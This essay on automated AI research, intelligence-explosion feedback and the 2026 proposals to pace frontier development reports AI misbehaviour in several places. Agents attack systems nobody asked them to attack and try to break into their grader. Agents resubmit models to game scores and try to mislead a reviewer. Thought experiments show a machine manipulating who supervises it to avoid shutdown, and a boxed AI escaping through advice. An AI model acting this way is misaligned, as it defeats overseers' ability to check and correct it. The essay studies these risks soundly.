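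METR started a follow-up study, but many developers no longer wanted to do any of their work without AI. The people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to drop out, so METR considered the new data unreliable. It has since surveyed technical workers instead, who reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. The people in METR's survey probably had weaker models, and they had less connection to the company selling them.

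METR's *time horizon* measures ability instead of productivity. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic also says horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in an earlier period.

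That change is evidence of faster progress in AI, but its cause is unclear because companies were also spending far more on chips, staff and training over the same years. The three examples also don't show that progress was still speeding up. A compounding loop should shorten the doubling time, but the examples imply that it rose from 2.7 months in the first year to four months in the second.

The latest horizon estimates can't settle this because METR has too few tasks that the newest models usually fail. It estimates a horizon from how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it needs many such tasks. For Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and it treats anything above that as unreliable. The true value could be 20 hours or 60, which would imply very different trends.

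Time horizons are also measured on tasks that somebody else has specified, which differ from open-ended research. Anthropic's strongest example of such research is from April 2026, when it asked a team of Claude agents to investigate whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

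The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could measure their progress at each step. Their method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which matters most for a laboratory trying to improve its next model.

Other tests have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite one experiment in which human judges rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. They also cite four attempts at fully autonomous research, which exposed weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it. According to the system cards that companies publish with new models, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but fails most complex debugging problems.

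### Whether the loop sustains itself

All this leaves open how a researcher's output could lead to an acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate when AI alone would keep AI progress accelerating if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stayed fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these steps multiply to more than 1:

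(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The first term, *r*, is the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the last term about 6.5.

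The remaining, middle term is the effect of more capable AI on research. The product is above 1 if this term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

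The estimate of the actual value comes from the poll of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If output has since risen fourfold, each point has added about 9%. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms increases research effort by about 48%, but the increase would have to be 100% for the acceleration to sustain itself. For that, researchers would need to have become about twelve times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four.

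The conclusion depends on some uncertain numbers. Algorithms may be improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's higher estimate, instead of threefold. The table repeats the calculation with that figure and with the lower gains from METR's survey. A result above 1 means that the acceleration sustains itself.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Researchers' output up 1.4 times | Up 2 times | Up 4 times |
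|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The top right figure corresponds to the published calculation. The figure below it exceeds the threshold, so anyone who accepts both the fast estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's estimate of their own productivity should conclude that the loop is already self-sustaining.

The poll was about how much more people produced, and labour is only part of research, so research effort rises by less than output per person. If labour has a third of the weight and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold rise in output per person increases research effort about 1.6-fold, and the estimate of 1.18 falls to 0.39. Cunningham and colleagues mention this point and treat their 9% as generous. Their judgement that the loop is not yet self-sustaining looks right, even allowing for a fairly wide margin of error.

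It's an average over 16 points, however, and they think the return has been rising. Suppose the first 11 points increased output only 1.4-fold and the last 5 raised it from there to fourfold. Each of the last 5 would then have added about 23%, well above the threshold, even though the average stayed below it. Nobody has measured the gain from one model to the next well enough to rule this out.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and only a first draft. They identified the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress as the least certain step in the chain. They also listed several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

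The calculation also leaves out the feedback from revenue. More capable AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model more capable. Even if the feedback through algorithms is too weak by itself to cause an intelligence explosion, the two together might be strong enough. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to do as well as what it earns.

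An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep improving at algorithmic work that a computer can check, while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across the board, and think breakthroughs in mathematics could come alongside slow progress in messier fields.

### The case for expecting acceleration

Anthropic believes AI development is probably heading towards compounding efficiency gains. It argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is now very good at this work. People could therefore spend their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest. Anthropic thinks that even a Claude that never acquires good research judgement would produce "compounding acceleration".

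This is a good argument that AI speeds up research, but a weak one that the speedup compounds. If every researcher directs ten times as much work as before, and the multiple then stays at ten, progress speeds up once and settles at the new pace. The speedup compounds only if each new model raises the multiple again, by enough to make up for problems getting harder.

Chan and colleagues put more weight on what happens when AI can do nearly all the work. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. They write that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of an AI system at once. They think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. Their concern is more informative than an outsider's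 because they know their companies' unpublished results, but the value of those companies depends on rapid progress.

The paper's claims are more cautious than the headlines about it. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, mentions the authors' warning that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. The authors are bolder about timing. According to a Korean report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, they think that within two years AI could do most of the complex research projects that now take people months.

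Recent forecasts have given higher odds to the automation of AI research than to a large acceleration in AI progress. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark had nine more months of evidence, but the forecasts are also compatible, because an AI might build its successor alone and take just as long as people do.

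### What compounding would look like

The loop has begun to compound if, with the same chips and staff, a laboratory's algorithms improve twice as fast with one new coding agent, four times as fast with the next and eight times as fast with the one after. A single jump in pace is not enough, as is also true of a program that improves itself.

No company keeps its chips and staff fixed, so it is hard to tell from the outside how much AI is speeding up its research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses this with a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, an improvement in one development cycle leads to larger ones in later cycles. In this model the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid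 while the number is below 1, so a sharp upturn in capability scores could be a late warning or a false alarm.

A laboratory could get much better evidence by randomly assigning half its research teams the newest model and the other half the previous one, with equal computing power for each half. After a few months, it would test each half's improvements in a full-size training run. If the newer model scored one point higher on the capabilities index, its teams would have to do about 15% better than the others to reach the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. A single result like that could be due to luck or unusually easy research problems. The same result over three or four generations of models, as the remaining problems got harder, would be strong evidence that the loop had begun to compound.

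The companies already have most of the other data needed. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Outsiders currently have only fragments of this information. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the share itself. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it might now be anything from a trivial fraction to most of the total. Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports on several of these quantities.

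The time between generations is easier to observe. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if this time falls rapidly towards zero. If a new model keeps taking months to train and test, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't follow the curves that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky drew. The clearest outward sign that those curves had started to apply would be a laboratory developing each model in half the time of the one before, without the improvements getting smaller.

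## From a fast transition to loss of control

A laboratory that developed each model in half the time of the one before could still keep all of them under control, as long as they did what people asked and stopped when people told them to. To get from speed to loss of control, the argument needs three more premises:

- Checking a new system takes human time.
- The system's aims may differ from those of the people who built it.
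- The advantage it gains before anyone finds the fault is large enough to matter.

### Three generations in one check

Suppose a proper check of a new system takes three months. If a new generation arrives every twelve months, the developer finishes checking one system nine months before the next is due. If the interval falls to one month, three more generations arrive during the check. By the time reviewers find a fault in the first system, it may have helped to design the second, which may have helped to design the third. Hiring more reviewers would let the developer check all of them at once, but each check would still take three months.

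The developer could avoid this by waiting for each check to finish, but it would then produce four generations a year instead of twelve. The example also assumes that the developer won't wait, perhaps because it thinks a competitor won't.

Checks may also take longer as systems improve. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that some problems are hard to find in a short test, including those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory.

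A late check is dangerous only if the system has a fault that makes it act against people's wishes. Minsky's hypothetical chess machine, which turns the universe into computers to play better, shows how a harmless task could lead to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a real but much milder case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program grading them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. The agents' aims clearly differed from their developer's, but they seem to have been aiming for a good test result, which is very different from seeking power.

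The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it doesn't establish the third premise. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet, though he gives no calculation to support this.

### The off-switch and the locked house

Good's 1965 proviso was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Such a machine would have to know how people could control it, tell them truthfully and let them do it. A machine that docile is already more or less under control, so its advice would be most useful for controlling other machines. Good assumed that docility was possible but not certain, and he doesn't explain in the passage how to produce it.

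In 1970 Good considered what would happen if the machine were not docile. Some people had suggested that its operators keep a hand on the power switch. Good answered, in a passage *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should, if possible, watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

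Good assumed here that the machine would act to stay switched on. He gave no reason, but Minsky's reasoning about subgoals provides one, since a machine can do very little towards any goal while it is off. Good also assumed that people would keep taking the machine's advice about who should supervise it. His scenario doesn't depend on speed. It could take thirty years, and people could reject the advice at any of the early steps. A fast transition would make that harder because people would have less time to notice where the advice was leading.

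Drexler thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge answered in 1993 with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Each minute of theirs gives you almost two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way out within a few years of your own time. In another version of the essay, you escape by giving your masters "helpful advice" that happens to set you free.

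Extra thinking time gives the prisoner only a limited advantage, because the masters decide how often to communicate. If they read one message a day and act on it only after careful study, the prisoner has few chances to influence them and learns little from each attempt. The version of the argument that relies on advice is more convincing, because people would build such a machine for its advice and would have to act on some of it. Vinge also assumes that the machine wants to escape. This assumption is easy to miss because his example confines a human being, and people dislike being locked up. A machine might have no reason to escape unless confinement interfered with something it was trying to do.

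Vinge also argued that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to work, they would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine. Competition would therefore favour the more dangerous design. The argument assumes that the builders want to win, but it makes no assumption about the machine's goals. He thought the same pressure would defeat a ban, because a government that forbade the technology would merely ensure that somebody else got it first.

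### Deployment outside the laboratory and inside it

In all three arguments, people have already given the machine some influence, such as a say in appointments or an audience for its advice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base the main objection on this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Meanwhile, people decide where to use each system and what it may do. Even a very clever system has little power until somebody connects it to something important, and people can insist that it prove reliable on less important work first.

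The record so far supports them on diffusion. Around the start of December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that AI had still not automated any white-collar job from end to end, though he expected this to begin within a year or two (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*).

But a company can set a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends, without having to persuade a hospital to buy the model or a factory to reorganise around it, so most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe disappears. In November 2026 METR reported that AI's help was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most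 powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, the most capable systems may do their most important work where outsiders can't see it.

Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build its successor, because that is riskier than release. This is a sensible default, but the two uses carry different dangers. A model might be unsafe to release because criminals could trick it into helping them make weapons, yet be fairly safe for a few hundred vetted researchers to use. Another model might be harmless in public use but damage its successor's training without anyone noticing.

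The reply about laboratories answers the claim that diffusion is slow, but not the claim that people control deployment. People at the company still decide what the model may access, but only a small group makes that decision, often in secret and under pressure from competitors. A system that escaped their control would start with power only over computers. To do comparable harm elsewhere, it would need help from people or machines outside, and Drexler's assemblers, which could provide that help, do not exist.

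### Whether AI can speed up the checking

If AI also made checking twelve times faster, the three-month check would take about a week and nobody would fall behind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to correct, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

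For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a new training method. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code to make sure that the method didn't use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about half an hour on one chip to retrain a small open model. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, using

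share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

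Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten misbehaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably did well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour in model fees compared with $150 for a researcher.

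Another experiment is closer to what an intelligence explosion would require, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the version that Anthropic released, which closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, whereas in the main experiment that audit had served as an independent test.

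A second review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods were included in the reported results. The reviewer was again Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it probably caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning. Good had worried about a machine that chose its own operators, and a model that checks copies of itself raises a similar concern.

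The study's most important limit is that people had already characterised all ten faults well enough to write tests for them, whereas checking a new system also means finding faults that nobody has seen before. Some of these may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each test of a remedy would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment, the work of making a system's aims match people's, may improve more slowly than capability. Anthropic had concluded from its earlier experiment with weak supervisors that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing good tests.

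*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes what could go wrong where no good test exists. Agents under pressure to produce convincing work would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model might also share the same blind spots, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right. People could then combine many flawed results into a confident but mistaken judgement that a system was safe.

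Even large gains on part of the work might not be enough. Suppose AI speeds up 60 days of the 90-day check by a factor of twelve, while the other 30 days consist of human judgement or long observation. The check would still take 35 days, slightly longer than the month between generations. Cutting it from 90 days to 35 might, however, make it much easier for a company to accept a short wait.

### Decisions that a fast transition would compress

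Checking AI systems is only one of the things people would have to do faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

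Ships would take as long as ever to cross the Atlantic, so faster research wouldn't shorten a naval crisis to 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a better version of the comparison, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People face the usual number of new weapons, industries and political movements, with a tenth of the time to think about each. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The American drug regulator met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

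The decisions they have in mind include how to control new weapons of mass destruction, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, who owns resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have. Most of these would arise even if every machine were perfectly obedient, so they don't depend on the premise about aims. A society that kept control of its machines could still make a terrible decision because it had a week to decide instead of two years.

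Good suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of machine ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could help with many decisions, but argue that some can't wait for it, because new weapons might arrive before superintelligence does. An agreement to share power is also easier to reach while nobody knows who will have the most, and that opportunity disappears once one side is clearly ahead.

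### The 2026 proposals to slow automated research

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of a slowdown, but did not ask for one. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter.

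Amodei went further in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. But he wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

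On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki then proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal.

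*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a possible law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block the training or the use. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic announced a 14-day version of this restriction for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

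In the example with monthly generations, a 90-day wait would just cover the three-month check, and a 14-day wait would cover about a sixth of it. The wait would keep an unchecked model from helping to design its successors during that time, which addresses the first premise directly, but it would do much less to slow progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers carried on with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a very uncertain takeoff model, but the reason for them is sound. On this estimate, the waiting period alone would not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted.

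Several critics consider the proposals far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His reasoning is close to Vinge's argument against a ban, though Amodei thinks a slower pace is still possible.

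Others object to any such rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since only large laboratories could afford the costs. Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, which would address much of this complaint if the law defines them well. President Trump opposes broad restrictions. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". This is unsurprising, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

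Some academics doubt that there is a problem to solve. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted by Scientific American, says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". The companies have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful, but those reasons can't fully explain why Anthropic would delay its next model.

By early December 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic supported binding or shared limits of some kind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had called for regulation. Still, Ya Libnan reports no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Democrats' midterm victories may lead to a more serious attempt at legislation in the new Congress, which would face Trump's opposition. Anthropic's 14-day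 wait is voluntary, and Amodei describes it as an experiment.
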